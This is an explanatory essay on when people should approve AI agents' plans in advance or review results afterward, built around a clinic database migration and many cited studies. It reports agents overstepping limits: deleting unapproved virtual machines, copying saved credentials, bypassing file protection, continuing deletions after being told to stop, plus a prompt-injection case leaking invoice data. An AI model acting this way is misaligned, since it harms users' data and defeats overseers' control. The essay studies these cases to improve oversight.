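# Approving AI plans in advance and judging their results afterward

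## The two moments at which people can judge an AI's actions

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check and correct what AI systems do, and are accountable for it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes it a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems. Most established forms of oversight were developed for systems that give answers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that these forms assume there are identifiable points at which a person can step in. For example, a doctor can review a diagnosis suggested by a program before using it.

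An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, such as running programs, editing files and sending messages. It sometimes takes hundreds of actions on one request, and the person who made the request may see none of them as they happen. The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts and whose judgment ought to control it. The word comes from economics, where it means anyone who delegates work to someone better informed about it. Baum and colleagues keep these terms but drop the usual assumption that the agent has its own interests, which the right incentives can align with the principal's. An AI agent may simply have picked up dispositions that differ from what the principal wanted.

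A principal can judge an agent's work before or after the agent does it. In *advance approval*, a principal authorizes an action or plan before the agent carries it out. In *after-the-fact review*, a principal judges an action once some of its results are in. Auditors of public money have long made the same distinction. INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (1977), a charter for the world's national audit offices, separates pre-audit from post-audit and requires every such office to do post-audits, whether or not it also does pre-audits.

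### A clinic moves its records

Suppose a medical clinic with an aging patient database and too many billing errors asks an AI agent to move the records to a new database and reduce the errors. The clinic is the principal, and its manager judges the agent's actions on the clinic's behalf. Before changing anything, the agent sends her a *plan*, which sets out the steps it proposes to take and the results it expects from them.

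| Step | When the result shows | Can the clinic take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the patient records into the new database | Within hours, if someone compares the two | Yes, by erasing the copy and starting again |
| 2. Switch the clinic's systems to the new database | Within days, as staff use it | Yes, while the old database exists |
| 3. Delete the old database, the only other full copy | When somebody first looks for a record that the new one lacks, perhaps years later | No |
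| 4. Email the patients about the move | Within days, as patients reply | No |
| 5. Change the billing rules | After months, as insurers pay or refuse the claims | In part: the old rules can come back, but the bills have gone out |

A *result* is whatever an action brings about, expected or not. Here the results arrive so far apart that the manager could not judge the whole job at once. The steps also depend on one another. The clinic can reverse the switch in an afternoon while the old database exists, but once the agent deletes that database, the switch becomes permanent too.

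Real agents have done the equivalent of step 3. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, in a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) classified by the company's own model. But people delegate whole jobs, and if that rate held for a job of 250 calls, an average of two would be irreversible.

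### From proposal to consequence

The agent proposes a plan, and the manager approves, changes or refuses it. The agent acts, and the manager judges the results. Depending on her judgment, the clinic then restores a file, rewrites the agent's instructions, demands its money back, or does nothing.

Baum and colleagues divide an agent's run into specification, action and inspection. They match these phases to the five functions that the engineer Thomas Sheridan gave to the human supervisor of an automated system, who plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes, and learns for next time. Planning and teaching come before the action, monitoring and intervening happen during it, and learning comes after. Monitoring and intervening are difficult because the more an agent does unattended, the less a person can watch without losing the benefit of delegating.

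When the manager approves a plan, she has a description of it and a forecast of its results, but no actual results to compare with the forecast. How much she can catch also depends on how much work a single approval covers. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the manager approves only the plan to "delete the old database", for example, she won't see that the command names the wrong server.

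Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to permit a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users approve single actions by reflex. Most of those actions are probably also harmless, so inattention alone may not explain the gap. Since August 2026, an automated check has by default approved or blocked single actions in the user's place on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems in live use, which would include the clinic's deletion.

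Approval also has to come while people can still refuse. An agent that deletes a database and then asks whether that was all right is providing what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls "notification rather than control".

### Watching and interrupting

Live monitoring falls between approval and review, and means watching the agent as it works and stopping it when something looks wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need live monitoring. Testing in advance leaves gaps because nobody can list every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take, and checking the finished output misses errors that don't show up in it.

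Developers, at least, watch agents less than they should if that argument is right. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of programming agents and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before handing over a task, drafting the plan with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing the finished work. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They rarely monitored, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. The researchers suspect this is because developers split work into small tasks that finish quickly. The finding therefore concerns skilled people on short tasks. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025.

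Usage data from Claude Code, a far larger sample from a single product, suggest that as people gain experience they approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure passes 40%. Over a similar span, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. Claude Code also pauses to ask its user a question, more than twice as often on highly complex tasks as on simple ones.

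An interruption combines the other two judgments. If the manager stops the agent after it has copied the records but before it deletes the originals, she is reviewing the copying and refusing the deletion. She can do this only if there is enough time between the two steps. If the agent issues the delete command two seconds after the switch, a person watching the screen can judge the deletion only afterward.

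*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints, live monitoring and review in batches as separate modes of oversight. It advises organizations that deploy agents to choose a combination of these and match their intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

### What a judgment can do

A judgment can block an act, teach somebody something, or assign consequences. For public spending, INTOSAI linked these effects to when the audit happens. An audit beforehand can prevent damage, but it creates too much work and blurs responsibilities. An audit afterward highlights who is responsible, may lead to compensation, and may keep breaches from recurring.

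Only a judgment made before an act can block it. Refusing step 3 in advance saves the records, which no verdict a week later can do, however harsh. Review after the fact prevents harm indirectly. The clinic can sometimes undo the act, as with a faulty copy, and later cases may go better because someone has learned from this one or fears the penalty next time.

Judging an AI agent's actions, either before or after it acts, can help its developer train it or help the principal learn how far to trust it, but the lessons differ with the timing. Ought, a research organization, gave the example of an AI that advises on business decisions. Its developers could train it on the returns its decisions earned, which favors actions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate actions that a well-equipped supervisor endorses beforehand, which favors actions that look good in foresight. The second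 method can teach the AI only what the supervisor could work out in advance.

The result of a decision is more useful to people who will face similar decisions again. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) compares learning from results to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck. Each card is evidence about the proportion of red cards, but this helps only someone who will draw from the same deck, or a similar one, again. The clinic sends out bills every working day, so it can learn from the results. It replaces its database perhaps once in fifteen years, so it will have little use for what it learns from a botched deletion. The agent's developer could use the lesson at once, because its next customer may be another clinic.

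Several parties can face consequences. The clinic can take away the agent's permission to delete, the manager may lose her job, and the developer may owe damages. Approval complicates this because whoever signed the plan shares responsibility for the act. This is presumably part of what INTOSAI meant by blurred responsibilities.

### Good decisions and good results

Anyone who reviews an action afterward knows how it turned out, and it is tempting to read the quality of the decision straight off the result. Decision analysts regard this as an elementary mistake. Baron and Hershey quote one of them, Ward Edwards, from 1984: "A decision is therefore a bet", and whether it was a good one depends on the stakes and the odds. Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine, crosses the two qualities and gives each combination a name.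 Applied to the clinic's third step, the table looks like this:

| | The clinic keeps every record | The clinic loses records |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision: the manager approves the deletion after staff have compared the two databases record by record | Deserved win. The new database works, as the comparison suggested it would. | Bad beat. A fault that nobody knew of in the new software destroys a month of records. |
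| Bad decision: the manager approves the deletion without any check | Dumb luck. The copy happened to be complete. | Just deserts. The copying had skipped every patient who registered before 2009. |

A good result can be very weak evidence of a good decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unchecked deletion loses records one time in 20, a checked deletion loses them one time in 1,000, and half of all managers check. Among the clinics that keep every record, 49% still had a manager who did not check, barely below the 50% expected before knowing the result. Among the clinics that lose records, the figure is 98%, so a bad result in this example is strong evidence of a bad decision. A reviewer who opens a file only when something has gone wrong will never see 19 out of every 20 careless approvals. Mark Otto, who wrote the column, considers dumb luck the most damaging of the four cells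 largely for this reason, since people are rewarded for it before anyone notices that the process was flawed.

A bad result is evidence of a bad decision only when the reviewer does not know what the manager knew. If the file shows that staff compared the databases, the loss of the records adds nothing to the case against her, but people tend to hold it against her anyway, which is known as outcome bias. A reviewer also has to judge the agent's proposal separately from her approval, because she may have stopped a reckless plan or approved a sound one without reading it.

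When a manager approves an action in advance, she judges only the decision, because no result exists yet. The outcome can't bias her judgment, but she also can't learn from it. That seems worthwhile for the deletion. It seems much worse for the billing rules, because nobody can tell from the plan whether the new rules will cut errors, and a clinic that waited until it was sure would never change them. When should the person's judgment come first?

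## How advance approval works and what it catches

Advance approval helps only if the reviewer can see what is wrong with a plan before the AI acts on it. That depends on what she gets to read and how much her approval covers.

A request for advance approval has three parts: the steps the agent proposes, the effects it predicts, and the authority it needs. In step 3 of the clinic's plan, the agent proposes to erase the old database, predicts that the clinic will stop paying to run two systems, and needs permission to delete files on the old server. Written plans tend to cover the steps best. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that developers had saved alongside their code and found that they most often contained implementation steps, the files and locations involved, and tests. The manager also needs to know what access she would be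 granting. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a request explain what extra access it would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. The clinic has such an alternative, since it could copy the old database to a disk and lock the disk in a cupboard.

The manager can approve the request, refuse it, amend it ("delete the database, but wait ninety days") or ask a question ("has anyone compared the two?"). If she approves it, the agent receives an authorization with a *scope*, which defines the actions allowed, what the agent may access or change, and how long the authorization lasts.

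People often set the scope of an approval by choosing a button. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for add-on skills that agents load, offers "allow once", "allow this session" and "deny". Allowing a session stops the repeated prompts but keeps the original limits on what the agent can reach. In Claude Code, the option a user picks when accepting a plan also determines how closely they will check the work that follows, so two people can approve the same plan and authorize different things. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists options from reviewing every edit by hand to leaving permission to an automated check, and warns that approving a plan is not blanket permission for any method.

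### Four things a person can approve

| What the manager approves | At the clinic | What the agent may then do without asking | What can slip past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | "Run this command to delete the old database" | That command, once | How the action fits with earlier ones |
| A whole plan | The five steps | Whatever carries out a listed step | The details of each command |
| A class of actions | "Read anything, but always ask before deleting" | Every action in an allowed class, while the rule stands | A harmful action in a harmless class |
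| A goal with limits | "Cut billing errors. Touch only the billing rules and spend at most $2,000" | Anything within the limits | A bad method that the limits fail to exclude |

A harmful action can look harmless on its own, so approving actions one at a time is less safe than it sounds. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the file has an ordinary name, and nothing in the request shows where the file's contents came from.

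In one study, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the exact command, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. A screen that combined the relevant steps into one statement of their consequence lowered this to 24.2%, though the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, which increased the median decision time from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 with the consequence statement.

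A whole plan shows how steps fit together. The manager can see, for instance, that the deletion follows an hour after the switch. But the agent may have written the plan before learning much about the clinic's data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests first permitting limited exploration, then requiring a separate request for any wider access the plan turns out to need. A principal can also check a long job at intervals. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a model of people's time to place checkpoints within multi-step tasks. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. People could redo these tasks, so the study is more about saving effort than preventing harm.

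Rules for classes of actions are meant to spare people from approving each action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they couldn't inspect or control. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, makes finer distinctions between actions. Its agents can edit files in the user's project folders and read logs without asking. They must ask before submitting any job and before writing anywhere else, partly because a stray edit could change the agent's own permissions.

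Engineers chose those classes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let ordinary people write the rules, and they were less well protected than people who judged every action. The study had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. People who first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who judged everything. Perhaps having set a rule made people feel protected. Assignment to the groups was not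 fully random, because Yan recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone.

Approving a goal with limits works best when software can measure the limits. In the automated laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent must get one sign-off before it runs a series of experiments. The approval card shows the sample wells it may use, the objective, the number of injections and the method. The software then automatically checks each submission against those terms. A goal like "reduce billing errors" sets no such limits, so an agent could meet it by billing for less.

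### What a reader can catch

A manager who reads that last plan can see that it has the wrong goal. She can also catch unacceptable means, such as a plan to email patients through an outside company that would receive the full patient list. And she can notice a missing constraint. If the clinic is in a dispute with an insurer about old bills, it needs the old database as evidence, and the agent may have no way of knowing that. All three problems depend on what the clinic wants or knows, which the manager understands better than the agent does.

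She has no such advantage with effects that nobody foresaw. Suppose a pharmacy's software reads the old database every night under an arrangement that everyone has forgotten. Nothing in the plan would mention it. She also can't catch an error the agent has yet to make, such as swapping day and month while copying birth dates, because the step "copy the patient records" is correct as written. (The agent may also depart from the plan altogether.)

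*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how well people catch flaws that are visible in a written plan. In the study, 248 people used an assistant running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for six simulated tasks such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Half the participants could edit the plan first. Separately, half could approve or correct each action during execution, which made four groups. Three of the six plans had flaws.

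Editing clearly helped with only one of the three flawed plans. The currency plan put two transactions into a single step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it never succeeded when people left the plan unchanged. In the groups that could edit, 10% and 13% of participants got the right result. Editing made no difference to another flawed plan, made the third slightly worse, and damaged all three sound plans. In the alarm-setting task, among people who let the assistant carry out the plan, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit it.

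Being able to edit the plans also did not help people judge which ones to trust. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one, and the average was about 0.50 whether or not people could edit. Someone who trusted every plan and edited none would have scored exactly 0.50. Most participants came close to doing this. They were right about the sound plans 75% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and group, but right about the flawed ones only 3% to 27% of the time. The researchers suspect that the plans were too plausible, because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

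The study probably understates what the clinic's manager could do. Participants had to learn an unfamiliar plan format and earned a bonus of only five pence for a good plan. They also had no private knowledge to draw on, whereas she knows about the dispute with the insurer. But if better agents write fewer flawed plans, she will have fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to make a sound plan worse.

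Reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the assistant makes while carrying it out. In the same experiment, 235 of the 717 cases with plans of the highest quality still ended with a wrong result, nearly always because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Having people approve individual actions caught some of these mistakes. In the trip-planning task, the plan was correct but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and letting people check each action raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Today's agents make such mistakes less often.

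### Bad plans approved, good plans refused

An approver can approve a bad plan or refuse a good one, and reducing one error often increases the other. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the screen cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2%, but approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. The second drop is only seven requests in 120 and may be due to chance.

Suppose it is real. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is far from normal working life. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and reviewers kept the same error rates, then out of 1,000 requests the better screen would stop three more unsafe ones and turn away 58 more legitimate ones. That is a good trade only if approving an unsafe request costs more than about 19 times as much as refusing a legitimate one. For the deletion it surely does. For copying a table that the agent can copy again,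 it probably doesn't. (In practice the error rates would shift as well, since people who rarely see an unsafe request tend to stop looking for one.)

The clinic would have trouble working this out from its own experience, because refusing a good plan leaves almost no evidence. If the manager approves a bad deletion, somebody eventually looks for a missing record and finds her name on the approval. But if she refuses good billing rules, the clinic keeps making its usual billing errors, and nobody can identify the ones the new rules would have prevented. A manager whose employer judges her by visible mistakes therefore has a strong incentive to refuse too much. Claude Code's users reject many plans, but the rejections alone don't show how many of those plans were good.

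Experiments avoid the problem because researchers decide in advance which requests are legitimate. The clinic could do something similar on a small scale by running the refused rules over last year's claims, without sending any bills, and comparing the results.

### Whether the agent asks at all

Advance approval doesn't help if the request never reaches the manager. Unless other software enforces the approval requirement, the agent decides when to ask. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it start deleting messages from her real inbox and continue after she told it to stop.

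*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well ten models decide whether to act or hold back. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer science students also labeled the scenarios. Compared with the students' majority judgment, the models made both of the errors an approver can make, acting in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have held back and holding back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have acted. These figures are rough because the students agreed with one another only moderately.

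Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks in which the model had to do the work with simulated tools and could stop to ask the user at any point. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the same cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the working tasks with a question. The working version also didn't show the model the proposed action or mention permission, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. Still, the result is a reason to distrust an agent's answers about its own caution, since a model that recommends checking with the manager before deleting a database may delete it without asking when it has the tool to do so.

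Written rules helped a great deal. The three models that Pochampally tested were 97% to 100% accurate when the right decision followed from an explicit policy, although these were simple cases. A gate outside the agent is more reliable still, because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files the agent derived from which others. When they let it block actions, the share of cases with an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, which also completed slightly less legitimate work.

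The wording of the model's question also matters. When a model in *DelegationBench* asked plainly for permission and received a yes, it went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. But nearly half of all the questions did something else, such as offering an alternative or asking for both permission and missing information, and a plain yes often didn't answer them.

### Approval as a matter of authority

The argument so far has been that advance approval helps the manager keep plans from going wrong. She might also want to approve plans because the decision is hers to make, even if the agent would have made the same one.

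In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. On five-point scales, the students rated the success of that task at 3.70 on average and their wish that the agent would ask before acting at 4.65. For the other four tasks, that wish ranged from 2.40 to 2.85. It was lowest for a higher-stakes task, picking the right version of an assignment to hand in, where the agent only named the file and the student still had to submit it. All 20 students called the missing confirmation the riskiest part of the email task. The researchers named the pattern *delegation regret*, in which a user accepts the result but regrets that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorized.

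The study separates the two motives less cleanly than the name suggests. Students also rated the email task least successful, so some may have wanted a better email. One student had told the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused, out of concern for the result: "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". All the students also did the tasks in the same order, with an agent that sends emails without a preview.

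*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that held the quality of results constant. Its 30 participants read logs of an AI assistant's work. In one log, a user insists on confirming every calendar entry, and the assistant later adds a sensible one without asking. When an assistant that had respected the user's preferences stopped doing so, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, although the outcomes were correct. When two assistants did equally good work, participants picked the one that kept to the user's limits in 88.3% of comparisons. These findings don't completely separate concern for authority from concern for results, because an assistant that ignores a harmless instruction may well ignore an important one, so a person who cared only about results would trust it less too.

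A more revealing case is one where the agent judges better than the manager, so it is usually right when they disagree about billing rules. Most of her vetoes then make things worse, which defeats the purpose of approval if that purpose is better results. This leaves open whether she still has a reason to decide.

I think a manager's authority gives her a reason to approve an agent's plans in advance even when the agent is the better judge, though that reason covers less than it first seems to. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to a second operation still has to ask, because predicting consent is different from having it. Likewise, an email sent in a student's name makes a commitment to someone else on the student's behalf, however well the agent wrote it. But the patient consents to the operation, not to each incision. Similarly, the manager can keep her authority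 by setting the goal and its limits and leaving the database commands to the agent, so her authority gives her little reason to approve each command.

The manager's claim is also weaker than the student's, because patients bear the consequences of her mistakes. A student may prefer an email they approved to a better one, but a manager who blocks rules that would have spared patients wrong bills needs a better reason than that the choice was hers.

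She would also have to know that the agent judges better. Plausible plans are poor evidence of that, since participants in He and colleagues' study trusted most of the flawed ones. Until she has seen how the agent's decisions turn out, she has both reasons to keep approving its plans in advance.

People can feel in control of an AI when they are not. In Yan's study, all three groups reported a high sense of control, including the one that let through 60% of the actions that went beyond its task.

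## How a plan changes between approval and completion

Even if a manager understands every step of a plan before she approves it, the agent will still run into a server that is down, a file in an odd format, or 300 patients who appear in the database twice. It then has to do something that isn't in the plan.

If a plan has 20 steps, and each has a 95% chance of going as predicted regardless of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that to 95% would require each step to go as predicted 99.7% of the time. A single step can also take many commands. If the clinic's move needs 250 commands and each behaves as expected 99% of the time, the chance that all of them do is about 8%. The real chances of a job running exactly to plan are higher than these, because surprises cluster when one wrong assumption about the old database upsets several steps at once. Most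 surprises are also harmless, but anyone who approves a long plan should expect the agent to depart from it somewhere.

The manager could ask the agent to plan for surprises. But if each of ten steps can turn out in three ways, and each way calls for a different response, the plan has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible paths. Reading them at one minute each would take her about six months of full-time work. A single instruction, such as "if any record fails to match, stop and call me", can cover thousands of paths, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

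Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything and extra clauses cost money to write. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, applies this idea to the objectives that designers give AI systems. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention it, because law, custom and a sense of what employers want fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over.

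An approved plan has gaps of the same kind, and an agent fills them whenever it does something the plan doesn't specify. Today's language models have learned many human customs from their training data, so they would usually avoid breaking the vase. It is less certain that they would fill a gap the way this clinic would want.

### Five kinds of departure

| Departure | At the clinic | Does the approval cover it? |
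|---|---|---|
| Filling in a detail | The agent chooses the order in which to copy the tables | Yes, if the manager would not mind either choice |
| Replacing a failed step | The copying tool crashes, so the agent writes its own script | Usually, if the replacement has the same effects and needs no new access |
| Changing a target | The agent can't find the old server under the name in the plan, so it deletes a database on another server | No, unless a mistake would cost little, as when the agent only reads the wrong file |
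| Widening the scope | The agent also deletes the old database's backups | No |
| Changing the goal | The new billing rules don't reduce errors, so the agent loosens the definition of an error | No |

The answers in the last column depend on whether the manager's reasons for approving would still hold. She never cared which tool copied the records, so a new tool rarely affects her reasons. She approved the deletion because staff had compared that database with its copy, and that comparison is no reason to delete a different one.

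OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that this family of models goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorized an agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the card. The agent could not find those names where it looked. Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

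The user had approved little beyond the three names. Deleting a machine can be safe or disastrous depending on what is on it, and the user had presumably thought about machines 1, 2 and 3. Once the agent substituted other names, the user's judgment no longer applied to any of the deletions.

The kinds of departure also overlap, so a serious one can look like a mild one. In another of OpenAI's cases, a user asked the agent to keep a data-processing job running, but the job could not read its files. The agent searched hidden folders for saved login credentials, copied them to the machine that needed them and restarted the job. This looks like replacing a failed step, but it also widened the scope, since the user had not authorized the agent to find credentials and move them between machines. OpenAI attributes this behavior largely to overeagerness and the model's assumption that an action is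 allowed unless explicitly and unambiguously prohibited.

### How small departures add up

Suppose the clinic's agent merges the 300 duplicate patient records, which seems like a minor change. The two databases now hold different numbers of records, so the planned comparison reports 300 errors. The agent replaces the comparison with a check that every patient in the new database also exists in the old one. The check passes, and the agent deletes the old database.

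The manager might have accepted each change if the agent had described it to her separately, but together the changes made a plan that nobody had approved. Before the deletion, she wanted to know only whether any patients were missing from the new database, and the new check runs in the wrong direction to detect that.

An agent can drift from a plan whenever it judges each change against its current situation rather than against what the manager approved. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) suspect in *From Plan to Action* that programming agents drift for this reason. The agent chooses each action mainly from recent events, and the original plan competes for its attention with a growing number of files and error messages.

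### How closely agents follow plans

Most of the measurements come from benchmarks. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans for tasks such as fixing software or using websites, and then carry them out with nothing to enforce the plan. The agents completed the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. For plans of more than ten steps, the figure was below 12% in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, though some combinations had few plans that long. The measure is strict, since an agent that does two harmless steps in the wrong order fails it. The models are also smaller than the best ones available.

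Departing from a plan can also be right. Liu and colleagues studied 21,120 attempts to fix software bugs, using four older models. The standard plan was to find the fault, write a test that reproduces it, repair the code and check the repair. Every model fixed more bugs with this plan than without one, and repeating the plan every five steps helped further. Still, the agents fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. In those cases, agents with the plan had written a faulty test and then failed it repeatedly. Agents without the plan had skipped the test and repaired the code correctly, so a manager who forbade all departures would lose these repairs.

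Reminders may not be enough when an agent's software discards old messages to save space. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), agents succeeded in 56.7% of simulated household tasks with their full history and in 22.0% when the software dropped older messages. Keeping only the plan did not close the gap, presumably because an agent also needs to remember what it has already done. The agents used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old.

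In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested whether following a plan makes an agent more likely to succeed. They used simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, along with a small set of office tasks. In each task, the agent could usefully look up either of two records first. They gave it a plan that put one record first, a plan that put the other first, or no plan. In 1,080 complete runs with three models, swapping the plans moved the agents' first choice by 82 to 100 percentage points in the shop and airline tasks. In those tasks, the rate of final success with a plan differed from the rate without one by between −6.7 and +5.1 points, which could be due to chance. Across all the tasks, including the office ones, the range was −19.4 to +8.3 points.

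These plans settled one early, harmless choice and stayed in the agent's view throughout, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would still follow step nine of a long plan. It does show that an agent's apparent obedience can be misleading. In a related test on the shop tasks, one model read a particular record first in 91% of runs when the plan put it first, 85% with no plan, and 0.3% with the opposite plan. The model could follow plans very well, but someone who had given it only the first plan would mostly have seen its habits. The clinic's manager could likewise overrate an agent that has kept to all her plans so far, if they happened to match what it would have done anyway.

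When the researchers reversed a customer's list of orders or reservations, the agents' habitual choice, the one they made without a plan, shifted by 63 to 98 points. So where a plan leaves a detail open, the order of a list may determine what the agent chooses.

The evidence from real work comes mostly from people's own accounts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files. Both agents stayed within their permissions but did more than the person wanted. In the survey, 62.6% expressed doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Because these accounts are volunteers' recollections, they show what kinds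 of departure occur but not how often.

Other AI models may miss the departures that matter when they review an agent's work. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. They gave eight monitoring models the record up to the objection and asked what the user ought to verify. The best result was 0.52 on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement with the decision that human reviewers had confirmed, even after software had organized the record for the monitor. When three of the models worked from the raw record, they cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of cases for the shortest sessions but 42% for the longest. The monitors ran with their reasoning turned off or set low, so these scores probably understate what they can do.

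### Approving the purpose and the limits

One remedy is to approve a goal with limits instead of a list of steps. Under US Army doctrine, commanders issue a "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended end state, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. The clinic's manager could write: "The purpose is to have every patient's full record in the new database. Until I confirm that it is there, change nothing in the old one." The agent could then handle a crashed tool or a duplicate patient without calling her, but it would not be allowed to delete anything based on its own improvised check.

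Intent is a poor guide for destructive steps, though. If the user in OpenAI's case wanted to clear out unused machines, an agent reasoning from that purpose could have justified deleting machines 5, 6 and 7. Treating the three names as a limit would have protected the user better. Officers also share years of training with their commander, and they rely on intent partly because they may lose contact with headquarters, whereas the clinic's agent can nearly always send a message. It makes sense for the manager to let the agent act on her purpose where mistakes would do little harm, and to hold it to exact names where they could be serious.

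Written limits work, at least for what they mention. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary requests with a trap nearby, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of a live system's passwords. When the request included a paragraph stating what the user consented to, Claude Code never went out of bounds. When the researchers removed that paragraph and changed nothing else, it did so in 17.1% of runs. They warn test designers that an agent with an explicit list can check its actions against the text without working out where the limits lie. A similar lesson applies to managers, because the agent has to infer any limits they forget to list.

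Agents sometimes break explicit limits. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had three models continue real programming sessions with a simulated user. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be protected against changes. After the researchers added a written rule against bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing it entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

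### Asking again

The manager can also decide in advance which events should make the agent check with her again. For the clinic, sensible triggers would be a missing target, a need for new access, or any change to the comparison that precedes the deletion. Each trigger takes one line to write and covers a large share of those 59,049 paths.

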